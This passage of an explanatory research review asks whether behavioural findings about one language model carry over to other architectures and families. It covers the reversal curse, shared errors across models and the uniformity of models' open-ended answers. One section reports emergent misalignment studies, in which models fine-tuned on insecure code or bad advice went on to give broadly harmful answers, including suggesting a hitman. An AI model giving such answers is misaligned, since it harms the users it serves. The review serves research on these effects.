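One component may account for a difference in performance between two architectures. Mamba-2 contains a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, much as a Canon layer does. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba-2's performance fell to that of gated linear attention, a simpler fixed-state design. The convolution contributed more to performance than the state-space mechanism did.

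The larger runs gave a similar result for Gated DeltaNet, which corrects its existing memory instead of just adding to it. It outscored an improved version of gated linear attention by up to 1.1 points. Once both had Canon layers, their average scores differed by at most 0.3 points, although Gated DeltaNet still led by 1 point on one test at the largest size. A researcher who had compared only the original designs would have credited most of the lead to memory correction.

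"Transformer" and "state-space model" can be the wrong categories to draw conclusions about. If mixing neighbouring tokens causes a behaviour, that behaviour may appear in a Mamba and in a Transformer with Canon layers, but not in an ordinary Transformer. A researcher can identify such a cause only by adding or removing one component at a time.

### When the same seed gives different starting weights

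Even removing one component can change more than the researcher intends. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a project that Qiushi Engine, an AI research system, planned and ran. The system trained small language models on at most 10 million words and compared repeating passages exactly with adding compact restatements of them. In one experiment it also removed part of the attention mechanism to see whether restatements helped the reduced architecture as much as the full one.

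Statisticians call the quantity at stake an *interaction*:

interaction = (benefit of restatements in one architecture) − (benefit in the other)

An interaction of zero means the benefit carries over fully from one architecture to the other. The first estimate was −0.69, which suggested that the benefit did not carry over fully.

Both networks used the same random seed but did not start with the same weights. A program draws starting weights from a single sequence of random numbers, in the order in which it builds the network. Removing a component changed that order, so later components received different numbers. Of the 140 blocks of weights that the two architectures shared, 53 started with different values. When the system copied the starting weights from one network to the other, the estimate changed to +0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. Removing the component still lowered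 the overall score, but there was no longer good evidence that it changed the benefit of restatements.

Interactions are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because they combine four scores. If each score has an independent standard deviation of σ between seeds, the standard deviation is about 1.4σ for the difference between two networks and 2σ for an interaction. Copying the weights removes one source of the variation, but more seeds are needed to show that the result would be the same from another starting point.

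Starting weights can't be fully copied between very different architectures. A Transformer and a Mamba have blocks of different shapes, so giving both the same seed can match the order of the text but not all the starting weights. This is why it matters that Michaelov and colleagues used six seeds per architecture. Differences in starting weights tend to cancel out over several networks, but with only one network per architecture they can look like an effect of architecture.

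### Tracing a failure to the training objective

Researchers have separated several causes of one behavioural finding, known as the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers used GPT-4 to invent celebrity names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could have learned the pairings beforehand. They then trained models further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

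The finding concerns facts stored in the weights. Strong models can often reverse a fact stated in the prompt. Even with this restriction, the title's claim about large language models in general soon proved too broad.

The training objective seems to explain part of the failure. A model that learns to predict the next word of "A is B" practises producing B after A, but not A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested this idea by comparing Llama with GLM, whose training included filling gaps in text. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama was never right. The two models differ in much more than their objective, so a second experiment, on Llama itself, is more convincing. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points, so its original weights had not made the failure inevitable. But the new method also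 let the model use words on both sides of a gap, which changes how attention works as well as what training rewards.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared three kinds of training. The first was ordinary next-word prediction. The second was filling in hidden words using the words on both sides, as BERT does. The third used a model that reads only from left to right. It received a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, then predicted the complete sentence word by word. In every task, training included some facts in both directions, so the networks could learn that the relations were reversible. The table shows accuracy on facts that the networks had seen in only one direction.

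| Task | Next word | Filling in hidden words | Next word, after a copy with hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between abstract symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The task with abstract symbols is the fairest comparison, because all the networks were Transformers trained from scratch. In the other two tasks, the network that filled in hidden words was a version of BERT with 340 million weights, while the others were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The Gemma model trained on hidden words had also been post-trained, and the one trained on ordinary sentences had not. The differences on those two tasks may therefore not come from the objective alone.

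Coda-Forno and colleagues then changed which words they hid. When they never hid A, the networks never had to predict A from B, and accuracy on the reversed facts fell to 0% on all three tasks, even for networks that filled in hidden words. The failure therefore also affects networks with objectives other than next-word prediction if their training never requires the relevant prediction. "Models that never had to predict A from B" describes the affected class better than the name of any objective.

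### How the design affects the result

Practice at predicting A from B is not always enough, however. Suppose a network sees "A is B" with A hidden. It learns to recover A from a B that stands to its right. In the reversed question, "B is ...", it has to recover A from a B to its left, which it has never practised. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, ask why the skill transfers at all. They studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens, and analysed a version with a single layer. Its score for A at a hidden position i is

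score(A) = Σ α(i, k) × Y(A, x_k)

where the sum runs over all positions k, x_k is the token at position k, α(i, k) is the attention that position i pays to it, and Y(A, x_k) is how strongly that token counts as evidence for A. Training on "A is B" with A hidden increases Y(A, B). In many designs, position affects only the attention α. The stored evidence Y(A, B) is then the same wherever B stands, and the network can use it for the reversed question if it pays B enough attention. Other designs add information about position to the token itself, so B on the left no longer provides quite the same evidence as B on the right.

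Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models on strings in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital, then evaluating them with the order reversed. With strings of ten tokens, a model that added position information to the tokens got 11.5% of the reversed cases right. One with rotary encoding, the usual method in current language models, got 43.1%, and one that adjusted attention by distance got 99.8%. All three got at least 98% right in the original order. A model trained to predict the next word got none of the reversed cases right.

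Training a network to predict hidden words can therefore reduce the failure slightly or almost eliminate it, depending on an architectural detail. This result comes from tiny networks trained on an artificial task. The researchers also fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on statements about parents and children in one direction only. The probability it gave to the right answer in the reversed direction rose steadily but stayed below that for the original direction.

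### Changing only the data

Changing the training data can also make next-word models answer reversed questions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every passage both forwards and with its words in reverse order, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that ordinary text doesn't solve the problem even at trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both directions.

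Their method works by showing the model the reverse order. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, left that order out. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched married couples, keeping the architecture, the original weights and the next-word objective the same. When they trained it only on statements such as "The husband of Alice is Bob", it never learned to answer who Bob's wife was. They then used a different set of sentences:

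- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

The last two sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet accuracy on the reversed question rose to about 50%. Only the data changed, so this is a clean test of its influence. The result shows that a next-word Transformer can sometimes reverse a fact it has read in only one direction.

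The result was also fragile. When the researchers replaced "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts, and often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names, and 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. A researcher who had tried only long names, or only one setting, might have reported that changing the data hardly helps.

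The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original paper's title. A Transformer that learns to predict next words will usually fail to recall a fact in reverse if it has seen only plain statements of that fact in one direction. The explanation based on the training objective gives some reason to expect the same of a state-space model trained this way, because it gets no practice at producing A after B either. But Coda-Forno, Jeon, Ma and their colleagues tested only Transformers, and their results show that details of the design and the data can change the outcome. Fine-tuning a small Mamba on invented celebrities would test this with little compute.

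Data can also have larger effects than architecture on ordinary tests. *Physics of Language Models* cites a comparison in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens from different collections of web text. Models trained on the best collection averaged 3 points more than those trained on a second and 7 points more than those trained on a third. Allen-Zhu's Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's with the same data, size and number of tokens, which he attributes to careful tuning. On a similar average, the fixed-state models of that size beat the ordinary Transformer by about 1 point at most. Two laboratories that trained different architectures with their own data and settings could easily mistake an effect of data or tuning for one of architecture.

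The researcher with the restaurant question could vary data and architecture together. She would take a collection of reviews that compare two restaurants and make a second version in which the reviewer's favourite always comes last. Then she would train a Transformer and a Mamba on each version, with six seeds per combination, making 24 small networks in all. If both architectures favour the first restaurant after training on one version and the second after training on the other, the order in the text is the likely cause, and she has some reason to expect the same from a third architecture trained on similar reviews. If only the Transformers' preference changes, she has found an interaction between data and architecture, and would need to know more about the third architecture before predicting its behaviour.

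## Whether released models make the same mistakes

Few researchers can afford to train large models, but anyone can ask existing models the same questions and measure how well one model's answers predict another's. Comparing scores isn't enough, because two models that each get 80% of the questions right may get different ones wrong.

### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called *error consistency*. They count how often two models are both right or both wrong, then compare this with the agreement to expect if the models' errors were unrelated. For models with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

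expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

They calculate Cohen's kappa (κ) from the observed and expected agreement. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two models with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 12% of the questions, so when one model gets a question wrong, the other does too 60% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were unrelated. Van der Wal and colleagues used the same formula to compare different seeds, but counted how often two models chose the same answer, rather than how often both were right or both wrong.

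Two models can have a low κ even when the same questions are hard for both, if their accuracies differ. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and the weaker model fails on everything that the stronger one fails on. They agree on 70% of the questions and would agree on 58% by chance, so κ is only 0.29, which is the highest value possible with those two accuracies.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks trained to recognise objects on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested the networks and ten people on line drawings, silhouettes and pictors that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On all three, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did. Networks from the same design family agreed slightly more on average than networks from different families, but the highest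 κ, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from different families.

The networks' mistakes had little in common with people's. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ between two people averaged 0.331. A network modelled on the brain's visual system had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network. Newer vision models may be somewhat closer to people, since *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45, though on different pictures.

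All 16 networks had learned from ImageNet, so their shared mistakes could come from the photographs rather than from their convolutional designs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) tested this. Two copies of one design, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on a version with altered textures, generally agreed less than two different designs trained on the same pictures, although the gap was small for silhouettes. The paper also tested vision Transformers, which process an image with attention instead of sliding filters. One Transformer's mistakes were more like those of ResNet-50 than those of BagNet-9, a convolutional network that can use only tiny patches of the image. The paper attributes this to shortcuts in the training pictures, which it says any sufficiently flexible design will learn. If so, a finding about ResNet-50 may hold for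 a Transformer trained on the same photographs but fail for another ResNet-50 trained on different ones.

Similar mistakes don't prove that two networks work in the same way. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. κ also doesn't measure which wrong answer a network gives. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, found that this can reverse a conclusion. Measured by κ, a vision Transformer's mistakes were more like people's than a ResNet's were. When they also compared which categories each network confused (240 possible mistakes among 16 categories), the ResNet was closer to people.

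### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest survey of language models' wrong answers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used published results from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. They then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to this agreement, with the others held constant.

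| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked among wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by sharing a company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by sharing an "architecture" | 7.6 points | No data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

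Every pair of models on the first leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on the second, agreed more often than they would have by picking at random. Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' departures from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was not clearly different for pairs from the same company.

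The 7.6 points for "architecture" do not measure the effect of a network's design alone. Kim and colleagues took the label from the leaderboard's record of each model's base architecture. Many models on that leaderboard were made by individuals who fine-tuned a large developer's weights, and the sample includes up to five models from each such person. Two models with the same label may therefore have started from the same trained weights, and so share their initial training data and even their random seed. Some or all of the 7.6 points could come from this shared history. Two models with different labels may also both be Transformers, so the figure is of little use for comparing Transformers with Mamba.

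Shared labels explain only a small part of the agreement. The regression predicts that two models of average size and accuracy, from different companies and with different labels, will choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Some of these pairs may be related in undisclosed ways. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

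The estimates are also less certain than the published standard errors suggest. The regression for the first leaderboard treats 60,726 pairs of models as independent observations, but the pairs come from only 349 models, so one unusual model affects 348 of them.

More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies and labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that models are converging as they improve, and cite evidence that their internal representations are also becoming more alike. But errors in the answer key could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the questions. Two good models will often give the same correct answer to such a question, and the leaderboard will record this as a shared mistake. These questions could account for half of the recorded mistakes of a model that scores 90%, but at most a tenth for a model that scores 50%.

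Shared mistakes also bias experiments in which one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own family. An experimenter who checks a finding about one Llama model by using another to grade its answers may therefore count a shared error as a success.

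### Tempting answers and hard questions

The expected figures of 13% and 33% are based on the assumption that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Test writers usually try to make at least one wrong option tempting. Suppose that, on every four-option question, 75% of wrong answers go to one option and 12.5% to each of the other two. Two models that err independently will then give the same answer on 59% of the questions they both get wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues observed on HELM. They acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores how hard each question is.

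Difficulty causes a similar problem for error consistency. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right, and each has an independent 60% chance of getting each question in the hard half right. Both score 80%, and they agree on 76% of the questions, which gives a κ of 0.25 even though the only connection between them is that the same questions are hard for both.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that allows for difficulty. One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the earlier paper. They borrowed a formula that exam designers use:

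P(model j is right about item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ sets how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counted as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option was one that models found hard to reject. The researchers then checked whether pairs of models still departed from these probabilities in the same direction. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

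However, the difficulty estimates came from the same models whose similarity was in question. If several related models inherit the same mistake, the formula treats the question as hard and doesn't count the shared mistake as evidence of similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost unrelated. The similarity reappeared as they added models from other companies, which disagreed with OpenAI's on some of the questions. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether HELM's models as a whole are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or so similar that the method cannot detect it. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the data alone can't determine which baseline is right.

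A researcher who wants to predict which questions the next released assistant will get wrong can use the raw agreement between models, because a plausible wrong option will probably mislead that assistant too. To find out whether the models share something that an unrelated network would lack, she has to remove the agreement that comes from the questions themselves, which requires answers from people or from networks outside the group.

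Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used an intermediate baseline to test 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Some excess agreement remained, with κ for identical wrong answers at around 0.14. But they calculated how often both models should be wrong from the models' overall error rates, without allowing for some questions being harder than others. For the half-easy test, this method would predict that both models are wrong in 11% of the cases where at least one is, while the true figure for independent models is 25%. Shared difficulty could therefore explain part of the remaining agreement.

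Tieman and Markou also tested whether models that write similarly make the same mistakes. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when a program compressed them together, which reveals shared patterns of wording and structure. The pairs that shared the most patterns had a κ of 0.17 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.09 for the pairs that shared the fewest. Similarity in meaning made no such difference. One kind of behaviour can thus help to predict another, but the relationship was weak and depended on how similarity was measured.

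Evidence is mixed on whether closely related models make more similar mistakes. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for difficulty, the two most strongly correlated of 276 pairs of models were a pair from the Phi family and a pair from the Llama family. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of other models. Those models estimated quantities, and their errors had correlations between 0.41 and 0.83, depending on the set of questions. Similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all have contributed. Mistakes in the key were probably not the main cause, because removing the suspect 5.5% of items changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

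### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Most behavioural experiments have no right answer. An assistant that prefers the first-named restaurant, for example, isn't making a mistake, so a researcher who wants to know whether other models share that preference may learn more from surveys of open-ended answers than from studies of shared mistakes.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. To compare answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity score is close to 1 for texts with very similar embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor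 about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, while a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues noted that two randomly chosen answers usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. But such answers usually respond to different requests, so one may describe a phone case and the other a new religion. They call this range a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) made a stricter comparison, between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Much of the original similarity therefore comes from answering the same request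 in a similar style.

An effect remained, since pairs of answers to the same request in the original study scored above 0.8 about 61% of the time, two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from Jiang and colleagues' analysis of repeated answers from a single model, so it is good evidence that models repeat themselves but much weaker evidence that different models give similar answers. The averages for different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the lowest is almost exactly equal to the stricter baseline.

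Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence that models agree, at least for this request. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the metaphors and record what each one compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 recent models, 80.5% used a river. Of the answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. So the description of two groups was wrong, but someone who had tested one model and predicted "river" for the others would usually have been right. Such predictions would have been less accurate on other topics, since time was among the least varied of the twelve tested. Rewording the request made the answers more varied. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and for about 35% with the most effective wordings.

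Neither study established how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so the models may be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, and left them out.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared models' answers with people's. It took 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had answered for an older dataset, and gave them to 23 models with public weights. Answers from two models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 exceeded the human average, and the other eight all involved very small models that often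 wrote nonsense in languages other than English.

This is the best evidence so far that different models give more uniform answers than people do, but it has weaknesses. Each request had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were on average four times as long. Davey and colleagues showed that neither answer length nor the choice of embedding program explained how often a single model repeats itself, but they did not repeat those checks when comparing models. Two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.857, well above the 0.750 for answers from different models, so testing one model many times exaggerates how uniform models are.

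All 23 models came from five families of Transformers. The higher similarity could come from the Transformer design, from the web text that their developers all used, or from post-training that rewards the same polite and thorough style. The survey included people but no other kind of network, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Forecasts and overall scores

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event had happened and 0 if it hadn't. The correlation between two models' errors, averaged over the pairs of models, was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster.

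The calculation makes the models look more alike than they are, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Suppose half the events happened, and two people independently wrote down random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25, without looking at the questions. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not evidence of a shared bias, and any effective number of models calculated from it would be too low. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would be fair only if those came from yes-or-no questions scored in the same way. The résumé ratings in Kim and colleagues' study have a milder form of the same problem, because every model's error contains the same human rating.

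A better test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. One of Spiro's simpler results avoids this problem. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so someone who found this tendency in one model could have correctly predicted it in the other two. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and the Transformer design as possible causes, but could not separate their effects.

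Models with the same average score can also differ greatly on particular tasks. Suppose an index averages two tests, and one model scores 90% and 50% on them while another scores 50% and 90%. Both average 70%, but someone who therefore expected the second model to match the first model's score on the first test would be wrong by 40 points.

### Why more models do not separate design from data

Kim and colleagues' figure for architecture is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate the effect of sharing an architecture from the effect of sharing training data. Suppose that sharing an architecture adds a points to the agreement between two models, and sharing training data adds b points. If every pair in a survey that shares an architecture also shares its data, the survey can measure only the sum, a + b. A difference of 8 points could come from the architecture, the data, or any mixture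 of the two. Adding more pairs of the same sort makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate a from b.

Comparing the models in a survey can't reveal the effects of what they all share, such as attention layers and much of the same web text, because no model in the survey lacks them. Even if 70 of 71 popular assistants prefer the first-named restaurant, the researcher can't tell from the survey whether a different design or different training text would remove the preference.

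The vision researchers learned more because they could train one design on two sets of pictures. A few released pairs of language models come close to this kind of experiment, including Mamba and Pythia models of similar size, and Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3. A researcher could ask both models in each pair about restaurants and measure how often they make the same choice. She would learn more about the effect of architecture this way than by testing another hundred assistants.

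## Repeating one model's experiment on many models

Researchers can test whether a finding generalises by repeating the experiment on other models. An early example followed Ettinger's finding that BERT tended to complete "A robin is not a ..." with "bird", as if the "not" were missing. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the same sentences to 17 models from six families. Only BERT and DistilBERT, a model trained to reproduce BERT's outputs, got every simple negated sentence wrong. The test had fewer than 100 sentences, however, so it can't show how well the other models handle negation.

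Lialin and colleagues also gave a wider set of tasks to 29 models from eight families. All were Transformers, but some read text in both directions, some read only from left to right, and some had separate parts for reading and writing. With few exceptions, neither these differences nor a model's size or amount of training text predicted its scores.

### Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with insecure code and no comment about the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Training on secure code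 did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

The rate differed between models from the start, with about 50% in GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. It also depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team had picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

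Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models with public weights, from four families. They trained each public model on insecure code and on secure code, using two random seeds for each. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model rated how well aligned the completions were on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is the difference in ratings between the insecure and secure versions, which removes any harm that fine-tuning on code does in general.

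The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 public models showed it with both seeds.

| Model | Weights | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | One seed only |
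| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | One seed only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | One seed only |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant | None |

The count of two depends heavily on the cut-off for statistical significance. Qwen3-235B counts as a success, but its effect averaged over both seeds (about 1.1) was smaller than those in Llama-3.1-70B (about 1.5) and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (about 1.8). A fairer summary is that the effect was strong in one public model, moderate or uncertain in four, and undetected in seven.

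Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters most, because the effect was correlated with the number of weights (r = 0.67) and was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion weights. However, all the public models of that size were *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Without an equally large ordinary, or "dense", model for comparison, we can't tell whether the effect depends on size or on this design. The correlation also uses an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

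The result also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. This helps explain why *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the effect as robust across families and sizes, since some of the work behind that description used bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples has caused broad misbehaviour in several model families, though insecure code has often failed to do so.

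A repetition can also miss the effect if training stops too early or the questions ask for answers in the wrong format. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, but its other answers were still no worse than those of the version trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

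### A relationship that held in several families

If the similarity between test questions and training examples affects the result, it might help to predict how far the misbehaviour spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, in 12 combinations of model and training set:

1. Before fine-tuning, they fed a model the prompts from the training set, recorded its internal activity in one layer and averaged it.
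2. They did the same for each of 822 other prompts and measured how far its activity was from that average.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the bad examples.
4. They collected its answers to the 822 prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated how harmful each answer was.

In all 12 combinations, prompts closer to the training examples led to more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. A separate study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

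One of the six models, Qwen3.5-27B, belongs to one of the hybrid families mentioned earlier. In a further test on 2,000 unfiltered prompts, its correlation was −0.86, about the same as for Gemma 3 (−0.84) and stronger than for the two other models tested (about −0.64 each). Results from one hybrid are weak evidence, but they give some reason to expect the same relationship in other hybrids. They provide no direct evidence about pure state-space models.

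Li and colleagues calculated the correlation of −0.73 over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so a prediction for one prompt would be less accurate. The relationship also fails for small changes of wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question spread its harm scores over 52 to 74 points out of 100, on average, and distance hardly predicted which versions would be worst.

Even so, the link between distance and harm is more useful to carry over to a new model than any single rate of misbehaviour. The rate after training on insecure code ranged from almost nothing to half of all answers, depending on the model, whereas the link appeared in every combination tested. A researcher could use it to decide which questions to ask a newly fine-tuned model first, but she would need access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial products don't provide.

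### Conditional sentences in 25 models

A study of how models understand "if" found much less agreement. Suppose Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and Paul doesn't mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money, although this doesn't strictly follow, since he might have been paid for something else. But if Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", many people conclude that there is pizza whether or not John is hungry. Linguists call the second kind of sentence a *biscuit conditional*.

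*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People drew the expected conclusion in more than 88% of the ordinary cases and 57% of the biscuit cases. Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2 scored above 75% in every language, while the researchers described DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 as staying near chance. Language made little difference to the average score.

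These scores cover 54 questions per language. Of these, 36 were controls that a model could answer by logic alone, and the other 18 were critical questions like the two above, half of each kind. Twelve models mostly kept to strict logic, so they got the controls right and the critical questions wrong. Eight treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected answer about the lawn and the wrong one about the pizza. A model that did this perfectly would get 45 of the 54 right (83%), and one that followed strict logic perfectly would get 36 (67%).

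Llama 3.3 scored 83% overall, but on the critical questions it was right in 97% of the ordinary cases and only 17% of the biscuit cases, so its high total doesn't mean that it drew both conclusions as people do. Much of the variation between models came from which of two fixed rules they followed. GPT-4o followed strict logic, while GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, used "only if". Someone who had tested only one of them would have wrongly predicted the other's answers about the lawn.

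Morosi and colleagues found no significant difference between open and closed models, between models with and without special training in reasoning, or between dense and mixture-of-experts models. They conclude that performance is largely specific to the model. However, the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect of design. If models of the same type typically differed by 15 percentage points, the difference between the averages of 17 dense models and 8 mixture-of-experts models would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the study would miss a true 10-point gap about two times in three. The labels are also uncertain for products such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose developers disclose little about their design. And since the comparison covers only dense and mixture-of-experts designs, it can't show whether a state-space model would behave differently.

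### Prompting effects and psychological tests

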